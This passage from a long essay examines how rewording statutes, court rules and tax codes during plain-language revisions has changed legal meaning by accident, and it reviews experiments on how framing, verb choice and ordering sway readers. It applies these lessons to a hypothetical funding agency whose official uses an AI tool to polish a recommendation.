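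The omitted clause has become central to an argument about qualified immunity. Under this doctrine, officials don't have to pay damages for violating someone's rights unless the right was clearly established at the time. Section 1983 doesn't mention it. The Supreme Court has justified the doctrine by reasoning that officials already had certain defences under the common law, which is law that judges develop through their decisions, and that Congress would have said so if it had meant to abolish them. Alexander Reinert, a law professor, argued in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* (2023) that Congress did say so. On Reinert's reading, the "notwithstanding" clause removed defences based on state law, including common law, and judges overlooked this because the revisers had deleted the clause.

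Willett, by then a federal appeals judge, took up the point that year in a concurring opinion in *Rogers v. Jarrett*, a suit by a Texas prisoner. He called Reinert's arguments "game-changing" but added that only the Supreme Court could act on them, since lower courts have to follow its precedents.

Critics have two main replies. The first, which is essentially the reasoning in Fleming Foods, is that Congress enacted the 1874 text and repealed the statutes it replaced, so a clause that isn't in the revision isn't law. The second is that even if the clause still counts, it had nothing to do with immunity. It may only have meant that officials couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that state law had authorised what they did. Lawyers in 1871 also thought of much of the common law as general principles that no single state had made, so a clause about the law "of the State" may not have covered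 it.

A court that always followed the new text would find the first reply decisive, but it would also have to accept "and laws". A court that presumed the revisers had left the law unchanged could restore the effect of the "notwithstanding" clause, but it would then have reason to read "and laws" as narrowly as Powell did. People who sue officials want the added words kept and the deleted ones restored, while officials want the opposite. Either outcome requires a principle that distinguishes the two edits.

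Deleting a phrase may leave a sentence's meaning intact if the phrase only spelled out what the rest already implied. Section 1983 still provides that an official who violates someone's rights "shall be liable". If those words were always enough to override state defences, the revisers' cut was only stylistic, and the error came later, when judges assumed that Congress had never addressed the question. Nelson and Jaicomo also argue in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (2026) that the revision did not undo what Congress had done in 1871. (Jaicomo works for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against qualified immunity.) Qualified immunity remains the law for now, but if they are right, an edit that preserved the text's meaning still misled readers for generations by removing a reminder of that meaning.

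### Courts that restored the old meaning

US federal courts presume that rewording a statute in a revision does not change the law. In *Fourco Glass v. Transmirra* (1957), the Supreme Court held that judges should not infer a new policy from a revision's new language unless Congress had clearly expressed an intent to make that change. The case was about where a patent owner could sue a company. The old law allowed a suit in the district of which the defendant was an "inhabitant". When Congress recodified the law on federal courts in 1948, it changed this to the district where the defendant "resides".

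The two words are close to synonyms, but the same code contained a general provision under which a company "resided" wherever it did business. If that definition applied, patent owners could sue a national company almost anywhere. The Court decided that it didn't, because the revisers had only modernised a word, so a company still resided in the state where it was incorporated. This was the same kind of accident as the one with "person" in Texas, and here the presumption prevented it from changing the law. The Court returned to the Fourco rule 60 years later, in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), after lower courts had departed from it.

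The presumption was harder to reconcile with the new text in *Muniz v. Hoffman* (1975). A judge had found a union and one of its officers in criminal contempt for disobeying an injunction in a labour dispute, and they demanded a jury trial. A 1932 act had guaranteed a jury only in contempt cases that arose under that act, which theirs did not. In 1948 Congress moved the guarantee into the federal criminal code and reworded it. The new text covered contempt cases under federal laws on injunctions in "any case involving or growing out of a labor dispute". Read by itself, it seemed to include the union's case. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that it didn't, because the majority found no sign that the revisers or Congress had meant to extend the right. A court that reasoned as the Texas court did in *Fleming Foods* would probably have granted the union a jury trial.

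In *John R. Sand and Gravel v. United States* (2008), a company sued the federal government for taking its property. The government had stopped arguing that the company had sued too late, but under nineteenth-century precedents judges had to enforce the six-year limit on such suits even if the government didn't raise it. The company replied that those precedents concerned an older statute, which Congress had reworded in 1948. The Court cited *Fourco* and held that the rewording made no difference, so the company lost.

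The federal cases don't flatly contradict *Fleming Foods*. "Resides" can easily mean what "inhabitant" meant, but "the person who paid the tax" can hardly mean only a person who paid it directly to the state. Texas judges also preferred the old meaning when the new words allowed it, as *Jones v. Fowler* shows. But *Muniz* and *Thiboutot* are hard to explain by the wording alone. In both, a revision had broadened the language with no clear evidence that anyone wanted a broader law. The Court disregarded the broader language in *Muniz* and enforced it in *Thiboutot*.

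An editor can't be sure a change in wording is harmless just by comparing the old and new sentences, because it also depends on how the people who use the text will read it. Documentation can help. The revisers of 1948 wrote notes on the provisions they changed, and judges have used these notes to work out whether a difference was deliberate. An agency could ask an AI tool to list its edits with a reason for each, but this would help only if the list was complete and the stated reasons were accurate.

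### Clauses that tell courts to ignore rewording

Some legislatures have enacted the kind of protection that Perry vetoed. When Indiana recodified its agriculture and animal laws in 2008, it provided that the earlier law would continue to operate as if the recodification had never happened, except where the state's code revision commission had expressly recorded in its minutes that a change was intended. This goes further than the Texas declaration of 1981, which stated the legislature's intent but left the courts to decide what to do if the two versions differed.

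Australia has a more modest rule that applies to federal legislation generally. Under section 15AC of its Acts Interpretation Act 1901, if a later act appears to express the same idea as an earlier one in different words for the sake of a clearer style, courts must not treat the ideas as different "merely because different forms of words were used". This disposes of the argument that new words must have a new meaning because Parliament would otherwise have kept the old ones. But a judge has to decide first whether the later act appears to express the same idea, which is often exactly what the parties disagree about. The section would help with "inhabitant" and "resides". It might not have helped the Texas Comptroller, because a refund provision without "directly to the state" arguably expresses a different idea. (Drafters have faced the same issue in restyled court rules and rewritten tax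 laws.)

The stronger clause has the drawback that Owen described. Readers can't safely rely on the new text alone, so those who want certainty must also read the old one. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the Texas bills, predicted that legal fees would soar as a result. That was probably an exaggeration, since most people would continue to use the new code and only a few disputes would depend on the old one. Still, the people with the least money for lawyers would be the most likely to be misled by the new text.

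The funding agency could adopt a clause of its own: if the AI-edited recommendation differs from the official's draft, the draft prevails. This would be cheaper than it is for a legislature, because the draft is recent and takes a minute to find. If the AI changed "may consider late applications" to "will consider", and an applicant later demanded to be considered, the agency could point to the draft. (The applicant might reasonably object to being bound by a document that nobody had published.)

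But such a clause settles what a text means after a dispute has begun, which is too late to change what the director thought while reading it. If the director approved a policy because of the edited wording, restoring the original wording doesn't undo the approval. The clause also would never apply to "remains free to consider", because that phrase doesn't conflict with the draft.

### How much the cases can prove

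Fleming Foods and Thiboutot show that rewording can change outcomes even when skilled editors have orders to avoid it, but they don't show how often this happens. A difference appears in a published decision only if someone notices it, stands to gain enough to pay for a lawsuit, and doesn't settle. The Texas refund provision had been in force for 18 years before the state's highest court ruled on it. The "notwithstanding" clause had been missing for nearly 150 years when Reinert's article made it widely known. Many similar changes may have gone unnoticed or cost each affected person too little to fight over.

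Counting the disputes wouldn't give a rate either. One database of court decisions lists 570 cases that cite Fleming Foods, but lawyers cite it for its general approach to clear statutory text as well as for recodification, and a citation doesn't mean a court found another altered provision. We also don't know how many provisions editors reworded without incident, though the number must be very large.

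Lawyers are also paid to search for differences that help their clients, and a judge may spend months on an omission of three or four words that a busy director wouldn't notice. But judges try to set aside tone and emphasis, which might well influence the director, so court reports contain almost nothing about edits that change a reader's impression but not the legal meaning. Researchers could better estimate how often editors change the law by accident if they drew a random sample of recodified provisions and had lawyers compare each one with its predecessor, without telling them which provisions had led to court cases.

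## Plain-language rewriting programmes and how they policed the boundary

Unlike court reports, the records of some rewriting programmes include errors that reviewers caught before a text took effect. The most detailed records come from the restyling of the US federal court rules, that is, rewriting them in plainer language with no intended change in their effect.

The federal rules govern how lawyers and judges conduct cases. Advisory committees of judges, lawyers and a government representative draft them, and a Standing Committee oversees the work. In 1991 the Standing Committee's chair, Judge Robert Keeton, decided that the rules were poorly drafted. The last of five restyled sets took effect in December 2024. Kimble, a legal-writing expert and one of the consultants who rewrote the rules, recounts the restyling in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules* (2025).

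The work was slow. The consultants prepared a first draft of each set, and a law professor serving as reporter wrote a memorandum on every change that might affect the law. The draft then went back to the consultants, and from there to a style subcommittee, the advisory committee, the Standing Committee and finally the public. Kimble remembers memoranda of 30 to 40 pages on the first seven Civil Rules alone.

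### The test for substance

A restyled version of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which determine what judges and juries may hear at a trial, took effect in 2011. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 23-24, 2008* (2008) record the committee's test for whether a change was substantive. A change was substantive if it altered an evidentiary result or a method of analysis, or if it changed a "sacred phrase", meaning words that lawyers had used for so long that changing them would disrupt their work.

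The notes that the U.S. Courts published with the final rules define a substantive change more fully. A change was substantive if, under the existing practice of any circuit (a region covered by one federal appeals court), it could lead to a different decision about admitting evidence or a different procedure for making that decision. It was also substantive if it reorganised a rule in a way that changed how lawyers and judges reasoned about the rule.

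This test is stricter than logical equivalence. The committee had to know how courts around the country had interpreted the old words, and a change failed if it *could* affect a ruling.

"Unfair prejudice" is a sacred phrase, and "stress of excitement" is in effect another. The latter comes from a rule that admits statements people make while still excited by a startling event. The draft changed it to "stress or excitement", but the committee restored the original because courts had interpreted it in hundreds of cases, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 22-23* (2010). Kathryn Schaffzin, a law professor, argued that the sacred phrases should be restyled too, in an article listed in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Symposium on the Restyled Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011).

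The committee was also supposed to reject any change that a significant minority of members thought was substantive. If a change was only stylistic, the style experts had the final word, even if the members disliked it.

The protocol didn't say how large a "significant" minority had to be. Kimble recalls that even a small minority usually prevailed. But the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of April 23-24, 2009* (2009) record that six members outvoted three on a rule about statements by conspirators. The three wanted to keep "during the course and in furtherance of the conspiracy" as substantively required, but "during the course" became "during". All the members agreed to keep "in furtherance of", because courts might have read the proposed "to further it" as requiring more evidence of intent.

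### One rule before and after

Someone who loses a trial can argue on appeal that the judge wrongly admitted evidence, but normally only if someone objected at the time. The old Rule 103(a) required that "a timely objection or motion to strike appears of record" but didn't specify who had to object.

The restyled draft put the requirement to object in the active voice, as guides to clear writing recommend. Because an active verb needs a subject, the drafters had to name who must object, and they wrote that a party could appeal only if "the party, on the record" had objected.

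This would have changed the law. When one of two defendants on trial together objected, federal courts had allowed both to appeal, because they saw no point in making the second defendant repeat an objection the judge had just overruled. Duane predicted in *Some Comments on the Proposed Style Revision of the Federal Rules* that courts would read "the party" as the one bringing the appeal, because they had already read similar wording in another rule that way. A defendant who relied on a codefendant's objection could then have lost the right to appeal.

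The committee agreed there was a problem and changed "the party" to "a party" in both places where it mattered. The final version is still in the active voice and easier to read than the original.

Tversky and Kahneman observed that listeners soon lose track of whether a sentence was active or passive. This is reassuring when both versions name the same actor, but when the passive version names nobody, an editor who makes it active has to decide who acts. If the funding agency's official writes "Late applications must be approved before the panel meets", an AI that makes the sentence active has to say who approves the applications.

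### What one public comment found

Duane, a law professor at Regent University, submitted the comment unpaid and hadn't had time to look at Rules 901 to 1103. The comment identified three definite changes to the law, including one in Rule 103(a), and several possible ones.

Another was in Rule 411, which restricts evidence about liability insurance. The original kept out evidence that a person was or wasn't insured when the issue was "whether the person acted negligently". The draft kept it out only when a lawyer offered it to prove "that the person acted negligently". A plaintiff still couldn't argue that an insured driver had less reason to be careful, but an uninsured driver could have argued that having no insurance was a reason to drive carefully, which the original prohibited.

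Duane had raised this in an email to evidence teachers in August 2009. The committee considered the example far-fetched but tentatively restored "whether" that November and confirmed the correction the following April. The change had got through even though the reporter, Daniel Capra, had co-written a treatise explaining that the rule excluded both arguments.

Rule 411 needed two more corrections. The draft had replaced "insured against liability" with "had liability insurance". A commenter pointed out that the original phrase could include protection under an indemnity agreement, while the new one suggested an insurance policy, so the committee restored the original. The drafters had also added the condition "if disputed" to match a neighbouring rule. The committee removed it because there were too few court decisions to tell whether it changed the law.

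The remaining definite change Duane identified concerned witnesses whom a court excuses from testifying "on the ground of privilege". The draft changed this to "on the ground of having a privilege", which implied that the witness had to hold the privilege. But in some states a husband can use his own privilege to stop his wife from testifying. The final rule avoids the problem by referring to whether the court has ruled that a privilege applies.

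The committee also reworded two of the phrases Duane had listed as possible changes, but it kept "an opposing party", which Duane feared might stop a defendant from using a codefendant's statement.

The committee rejected some claims that an edit was substantive. One commenter argued that replacing "controverted" with "disputed" in Rule 407 would lower the standard for admitting evidence of repairs made after an accident. The committee looked at how courts had applied "controverted", found no difference and kept "disputed".

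### How many errors reached the public draft

The draft that Duane read had already been through the reporter, the advisory committee, the style subcommittee and the Standing Committee. Even so, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules identified at least 12 substantive changes in the published versions of Rules 101 to 803. They were spread over eight of those 50 rules, or 16%. Four of them show how small the edits could be:

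| Rule | Original wording | Published draft | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | "the person accused of the sexual misconduct" | "the defendant" | A defendant charged with helping an attacker could not use certain evidence about the victim and the attacker |
| 609 | "its prejudicial effect to the accused" | "its prejudicial effect" | A defendant could complain of prejudice caused by a codefendant's criminal record |
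| 801 | "a statement" | "a prior statement" | The definition of hearsay would miss statements that witnesses made after testifying |
| 803 | "Records, reports, statements" | "A record" | The rule would no longer cover an official's remarks at a press conference |

This is the closest these programmes come to an error rate, but it is a rate per rule, and most rules contained many edits. A member of the Standing Committee remarked that the drafters had changed every sentence, so the rate per edit must have been far lower. The committee's test also counted changes that might never have affected a real case. But the 12 don't include doubtful changes such as "if disputed", changes that reviewers had removed before publication, or any that nobody noticed.

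Some corrections created new problems. After a commenter complained that the word "witness" was often superfluous, the reporter checked every use of it. The committee had already agreed to delete "as a witness" from a rule that stops jurors from testifying at their own trial. The reporter realised that without those words the rule might also stop a judge from asking jurors individually whether they agreed with the verdict, so the committee put them back. In Rule 412, the reporter noticed the change from "the person accused" to "the defendant" only after the committee's final meeting, while making a different correction to the same sentence.

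The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also reversed one of its own unanimous decisions. One rule allows lawyers to use another person's statement against a party who has "manifested an adoption or belief in its truth". In April 2009 the committee rejected a plainer version that dropped "manifested", because judges might find too easily that a party had adopted a statement. It unanimously approved "appeared to adopt or to accept as true" instead. Later that year it unanimously decided that "appeared" had the same problem and that the rule had to keep "manifested".

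Another level of review sometimes caught problems the specialists had missed. In October 2008 a member of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asked how the draft of Rule 601, on who may testify, would apply to cases that involved both federal and state claims. The reporter answered that the new wording wouldn't change the result, and the committee approved it unanimously. The Standing Committee then concluded that the drafts of Rule 601 and Rule 501, on privilege, might change the law in such cases, and it amended both.

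A layout change also caused trouble. The old exception for business records let courts admit them unless the circumstances suggested they were untrustworthy. The drafters made this qualification the last item in the list of conditions to avoid having a separate paragraph after the list. A reader could then conclude that the side offering a record had to prove it trustworthy, although most courts had required the other side to prove it untrustworthy. The rulemakers amended the exception in 2014 to put the burden explicitly on the opposing side.

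### Rule 56: from "shall" to "should" and back

Civil Rule 56 covers summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. From 1938 the rule provided that judgment "shall be rendered" in those circumstances.

The restylers had banned "shall" because drafters had used it to mean many different things. Gensler (2010) reports in *Must, Should, Shall* that the Civil Rules contained almost 500 instances, and that 375 became "must". Gensler, a law professor, was on the committee that had to replace the "shall" in Rule 56, which governs summary judgment. Members thought "must" was too rigid, because Supreme Court opinions suggested that judges had some discretion to hold a trial anyway. "May" seemed too weak, because other opinions treated summary judgment as close to an entitlement. They settled on "should", which took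 effect in December 2007.

Hardly anyone objected at first. A team of 21 professors and lawyers reviewed all the restyled rules, and 15 other people or groups sent written comments, only one of which directly addressed the new word in Rule 56, "should". In 2008 the committee proposed other amendments to the rule and specifically asked whether "should" was right. Gensler counted 48 written comments on the question and 25 witnesses who discussed it at hearings. Defence lawyers mostly wanted "must", and plaintiffs' lawyers mostly wanted judges to keep their discretion.

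The committee resolved the problem by deciding that "shall be rendered" had always been a sacred phrase. "Shall" returned in December 2010, and the text in Justia's *Rule 56. Summary Judgment* now provides that the court "shall grant summary judgment" when the conditions are met. The committee had not intended to change judges' authority either when it removed "shall" or when it restored it.

Gensler reports that Kimble criticised the return of "shall", which experts consider inherently ambiguous, but the ambiguity was the reason to keep it. Courts disagreed about how much discretion judges had, and "shall" let the disagreement continue, while "must" and "should" each favoured one side. The official may have a similar reason to keep the ambiguity in "may consider late applications".

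The number of objections depended heavily on how the committee presented the change. Reviewers who received an entire rewritten code mostly passed over the word, but when the committee pointed it out, dozens of people had strong views. A supervisor who receives two polished pages without a list of edits is in the same position as the reviewers who received the whole code.

### The case against restyling, and the reply

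Law professor Edward Hartnett opposed the restyling of the Civil Rules in *Against (Mere) Restyling* (2006), arguing that the benefits of rewriting rules purely for style didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Lawyers would have to relearn a text they already knew and work out whether any difference they noticed changed the meaning, and drafters might change the law by accident.

Even a perfect comparison of old and new sentences would miss some problems. By statute, a new federal procedural rule overrides earlier laws that conflict with it. Reissuing nearly all the Civil Rules on one day could therefore have made them override statutes that Congress had passed since the originals. The rulemakers had to add Rule 86(b) to keep the old order of priority.

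Kimble replies that fears about unintended changes "have proved to be unwarranted", and that only a small number of provisions, out of thousands, have needed adjustment. He doesn't give the number, and as one of the drafters he isn't a neutral judge. Counting adjustments also misses any errors that nobody found. Still, lawyers have had years to search the new rules for differences that would help their clients, so if there were many serious errors, they would probably be known by now.

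The benefits are easier to see. The restyled Civil Rules have 757 headings and subheadings, up from 359, and one provision on deadlines for answering a claim shrank from 43 words to 26. Kimble wanted the rules to work for a law student reading them for the first time. Hartnett's concern about relearning applies mainly to experienced lawyers and hardly applies to the official's recommendation, which the director will read once.

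Kimble's account also shows how much the drafters left alone. They couldn't renumber the rules or alter sacred phrases, and they often had to keep wording that came from statutes. If the advisory committee couldn't establish what an ambiguous provision meant, they had to preserve the ambiguity. Civil Rule 59(a) allows a new trial for any reason for which courts have "heretofore" granted one. Nobody could say whether that meant before 1937 or before today, so "heretofore" stayed. (Kimble's remaining constraint was that lawyers disliked bullet points and sentences beginning with "But", and the style experts usually won those arguments.)

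A language model asked to polish Rule 59(a) would very likely remove "heretofore", because plain-language guides tell writers to avoid such words. It would have no basis for flagging the change unless someone had given it information about the dispute.

### The tax rewrites in New Zealand and the United Kingdom

New Zealand rewrote its income tax legislation in stages, ending with the Income Tax Act 2007. Its programme focused more on finding errors after the new text was in force. Taxpayers and advisers who suspected that the rewrite had changed the law by accident could report it to the Rewrite Advisory Panel, a group of specialists from inside and outside government. If the panel agreed, it could recommend an amendment. Parliament could backdate the correction while protecting people who had already relied on the new wording.

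The 2007 act also contains a saving provision, which states that the new provisions are the old ones rewritten and are intended to have the same effect, except where a schedule lists a deliberate change. If a new provision is unclear or leads to an absurd result, readers must use the old wording to interpret it.

The saving provision protects the old meaning less than a clause telling courts to ignore rewording would. It would not have helped the Texas Comptroller in *Fleming Foods*, where the new wording was clear. The panel was therefore important for the errors that the provision couldn't fix. Taxpayers had little reason to report a mistake that saved them money, but the tax department had a reason to report it. The reverse was true when a mistake cost taxpayers money.

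The UK's Tax Law Rewrite ran from 1996 to 2010 and produced seven acts. The project team published draft clauses with explanations and invited comments. A consultative committee of tax, legal and business representatives reviewed the clauses, and a joint committee of both houses of Parliament then examined each bill.

The British rewrite acts restate the law "with minor changes", which the explanatory notes number and describe. This was probably more realistic than promising no change. Drafters who have to choose between two readings of an old provision can admit it, and readers can object to their choice. The UK's own Income Tax Act 2007 also let the Treasury restore the law's earlier effect by order if the rewrite had altered it.

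Disputes about the rewritten text still reached the courts. In *Derry v HMRC* (2019), an investor had lost money on shares and wanted to set the loss against income from the previous tax year. The rewritten act appeared to allow this. HMRC, the tax authority, argued that a schedule to an older act on tax administration assigned the claim to the later year. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the investor, based on the wording of the rewritten act. The case shows that a government department can sponsor a clearer text and then be bound by a reading it didn't expect. It doesn't prove that the rewriters had changed the law, since the two sides disagreed about how the acts fitted together.

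### What an ordinary AI edit lacks

The federal rules went through five drafts, and the specialists who reviewed them knew how courts had interpreted individual words but still depended on outsiders to find some of the errors. An official who asks an AI to tidy a recommendation may get it back in seconds and send it to the director within the hour. Applicants to the funding agency never see the draft recommendation, so nobody in Duane's position can warn the director that a word has changed. There is also no equivalent of New Zealand's panel. Once the agency has awarded the grants, a correction may come too late.

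The programmes also had people whose job was to question the edits. The consultants tried to improve the prose, the reporter looked for changes in meaning, and the two sides argued. An official who uses an AI is poorly placed to question its edits, having asked for them and wanting to finish the job.

A short recommendation with no case law behind it is much easier to check than a court rule. An agency that required seven stages of review for every memo would be better off banning the AI.

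But some of the safeguards take very little effort. An agency could adopt the minority veto by restoring the original wording whenever either the official or the supervisor suspects that an edit changes the meaning. It could also keep its own list of sacred phrases, such as "eligible" or "may consider", and tell the AI not to change them. Someone who knows how the panel applies those phrases would have to write the list, because the official might not realise that the panel treats "normally" as a presumption in the applicant's favour.

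These safeguards would do less to prevent changes in emphasis. Kimble mentions, as an example of the disagreements that required compromise, that reporters occasionally called a revision substantive because it "somehow changed the emphasis". The committee's test was mainly about rulings, procedures and legal reasoning, which suits rules that judges interpret closely. The sentence "The panel remains free to consider late applications" would probably pass an equivalent test at the funding agency, despite its encouraging tone.

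## Experiments on readers: same facts, different wording or order

A director who reads "The panel remains free to consider late applications" might take it as encouragement or might not notice the tone. Court opinions and committee minutes can't show which is more likely, because judges and rulemakers mostly look for changes in legal meaning. Psychologists test such questions by randomly assigning people to read one of two versions of a text and comparing what the groups decide. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their decisions can be attributed to the wording.

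Humans wrote the texts in these experiments, so the results bear on whether an AI that obeyed the rule perfectly could still affect decisions through its wording. But researchers usually choose wordings to test a theory, and they make many changes that no copy-editor would. A large effect from such changes is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an AI tidies a memo.

### Lives saved or lives lost

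In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), students imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

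Few wording effects are that large. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

Some of the effect seems to come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble's description covers both outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this with 18 versions of each problem, nine about gains and nine about losses, in which the description of each option included its good side, its bad side or both. The 906 online participants and 521 students each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay (2024) then ran a replication with 1,697 people whose demographics matched US census data. The mismatch explained part of the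 framing effect, but a smaller effect remained when both options were fully described. This remaining effect was uncertain until the replication, in which 477 people read full descriptions of both options, compared with only 97 in the original study.

The funding agency could apply this by telling officials to write "The panel funded 15 of the 60 late applications and turned down 45." The AI would then have fewer ways to frame the result, though it could still choose which number comes first.

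Professional experience doesn't reliably protect readers from the effects of wording. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 lung-cancer example came from a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which 238 patients with other conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians chose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of surviving five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after it, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents when the statistics were given as survival rates, and by 44% when the same statistics were given as death rates. The wording affected physicians about as much as it affected the other respondents.

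When researchers gave 259 certified public accountants and 648 students one problem about a disease and one about business, framing affected both groups. It affected the accountants no less on the business problem than on the disease one. In another series of experiments, with 1,337 participants in all, researchers adapted the problem to the jobs of financial advisers at a trade union, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Framing affected their choices too. The local government leaders are probably the closest match to the agency's director in any of these studies.

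Knowledge did protect the basketball experts whom McKenzie and colleagues described, probably because they already knew the information the frame hinted at. An accountant has no such fact to settle whether to gamble with a company's money, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable. If this is right, even a director who has run several grants rounds could be easy to sway on how much leniency is fair.

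### Verbs that assign responsibility

Editing a verb looks much more like copy-editing than switching from survivors to deaths does. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) asked 236 Stanford students to read about a Mrs. Smith, who accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. In one version "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle" and then "toppled the candle". In the other "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle" and "the candle toppled". The first version is agentive, meaning that a person is the subject of a verb describing what happened to an object. The two versions otherwise used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

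Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more, with an average rating of 4.83 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.01 for the other students. They also thought she should pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 in damage, 36% more than the $689 the other students chose.

In a follow-up with 179 students, the story also said how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. Readers of the agentive version still made her pay 26% more. The agentive wording added $153, more than a quarter of the roughly $549 added by raising the panel's rating from the lowest level used in the experiment to the highest.

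Fausey and Boroditsky also tested whether people would ignore the wording if they could see the event. They recruited 589 people online to judge the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Nearly all of them had heard of it. Some read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore", and in two of the three conditions participants also watched a video. Reading that Timberlake tore it raised the share of blame people assigned to him from 30% to 39%, and the effect was about the same with or without the video. More than half of the participants proposed a fine of zero, possibly because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the actual fine.

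The restaurant result has held up in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) reproduced both restaurant studies with a large sample of Americans. In its Croatian experiments, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. *'He Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) also found the effect among American undergraduates. The protagonist's race affected their judgments too, but it didn't change how much the verbs mattered.

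"She toppled the candle" means that she caused it to fall, while "the candle toppled" leaves the cause open, so an AI that changed the second into the first would be adding a claim. But in the story Mrs. Smith is reaching across the table when the candle falls, so readers of either version would assume that she knocked it over. A supervisor who compared the two drafts might well call the edit stylistic, and at least one judge has taken a similar view. When the sponsors of a California ballot measure objected to its official title, which began "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", the court answered that there was "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs".

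The agency's official could face the same edit. "The form reached us after the deadline" and "The applicant submitted the form after the deadline" can describe the same late form, but the second puts the blame on the applicant. Guides to clear writing generally recommend making people the subjects of sentences, so an AI following that advice would tend to write the second. That version would also be false if the applicant submitted the form on time and the post was slow.

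Readers have some reason to draw conclusions from the verb. In Buyruk and Boroditsky's *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event, described it and decided how much someone should pay for the damage. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, so the verb is some evidence of what the writer believes. This makes court records difficult to interpret. In trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, juries convicted in 76% of cases where the record contained the agentive "broke it" and in 70% of those with "it broke". As Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge, witnesses may have said "broke it" more often when the defendant was guilty.

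Their experiments probably show a larger effect than a single edit would have. They changed six verbs in the roughly 100-word restaurant story, all in the same direction. A copy-editor might change one of them, but an AI with a general preference for agentive verbs could change all six.

### A closing sentence for jurors

Before a US criminal jury deliberates, the judge tells it to acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Wisconsin's standard instruction explained this at length and then told jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". Defence lawyers argued that the ending weakened the standard, since someone searching for the truth would convict if the prosecution's story was only slightly more convincing than the defence's. Appeal courts rejected the argument, assuming that jurors would follow the explanation of reasonable doubt and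 disregard any tension with the ending.

Cicchini (2016), a defence lawyer, tested that assumption with the psychologist Lawrence White. They gave 300 mock jurors the same case summary, with witness testimony and closing arguments, and one of three instructions. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2016) published the results:

| Instruction | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt only | 16% |
| Reasonable doubt, followed by the "search for the truth" ending | 29% |
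| "Search for the truth" only | 29.6% |

Jurors who read the full explanation plus the ending convicted about as often as jurors who had read nothing about reasonable doubt. Each group had only about 100 people, so the estimate is rough, and the true effect of the ending could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 percentage points. The mock jurors also read a summary instead of attending a trial. Cicchini and White tested the same idea with different materials in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* (2017) and again found a higher conviction rate.

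Bauer (2017), in *A Criticism of the Cicchini and White Studies*, accepted that the instruction was flawed but questioned which words were responsible. The studies mainly emphasized "search for the truth", while Bauer suspected that "not to search for doubt" did more harm. Researchers would have to test each clause separately to find out. According to Cicchini's blog, The Legal Watchdog (2018), more than twenty Wisconsin trial judges had changed the instruction.

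An AI that added this ending to an official document would break a style-only rule, because "not to search for doubt" gives jurors a new instruction. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how well people who check edits can predict their effects. Appeal judges are experts in legal language and had heard the argument that the ending mattered, but they still seem to have misjudged its effect on readers. A supervisor at the funding agency would have to make the same kind of prediction with less expertise and no lawyer arguing the other side.

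### Order and headings

Reordering a list changes none of its words, but it can affect real decisions. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names on its ballots from precinct to precinct, which creates something close to an experiment. Miller and Krosnick (1998) analysed 118 races from the 1992 elections in the state's three largest counties. Order made a reliable difference in 48% of them. The difference almost always favoured the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running.

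Order mattered most to voters who had little other information. If the official's recommendation lists three possible deadlines and the AI moves one to the top, the effect should be smaller, because the director will also read the reasons for each. The effect might be larger in an annex that lists 60 applicants by name and score, where a tired reader has less information to tell them apart.

An editor has more influence through a heading, because readers use it to decide what to look for. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) examined headlines that were accurate but emphasised a secondary point. In the first experiment, 51 Australian undergraduates read articles that reported, for example, a small recent rise in burglaries and a much larger long-term fall. Some saw a headline about the downward trend and others saw "Number of Burglaries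 Going Up". According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, students who saw the misleading headline answered 46% of the questions about the articles correctly, and the others answered 58% correctly.

Worse recall didn't always lead to worse conclusions. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles noticed the mismatch and corrected for it, so their inferences "remained sound". With opinion pieces, the headline didn't affect memory but did distort what readers inferred. This may be because opinion pieces contain no plain statistic that readers could use to correct the headline.

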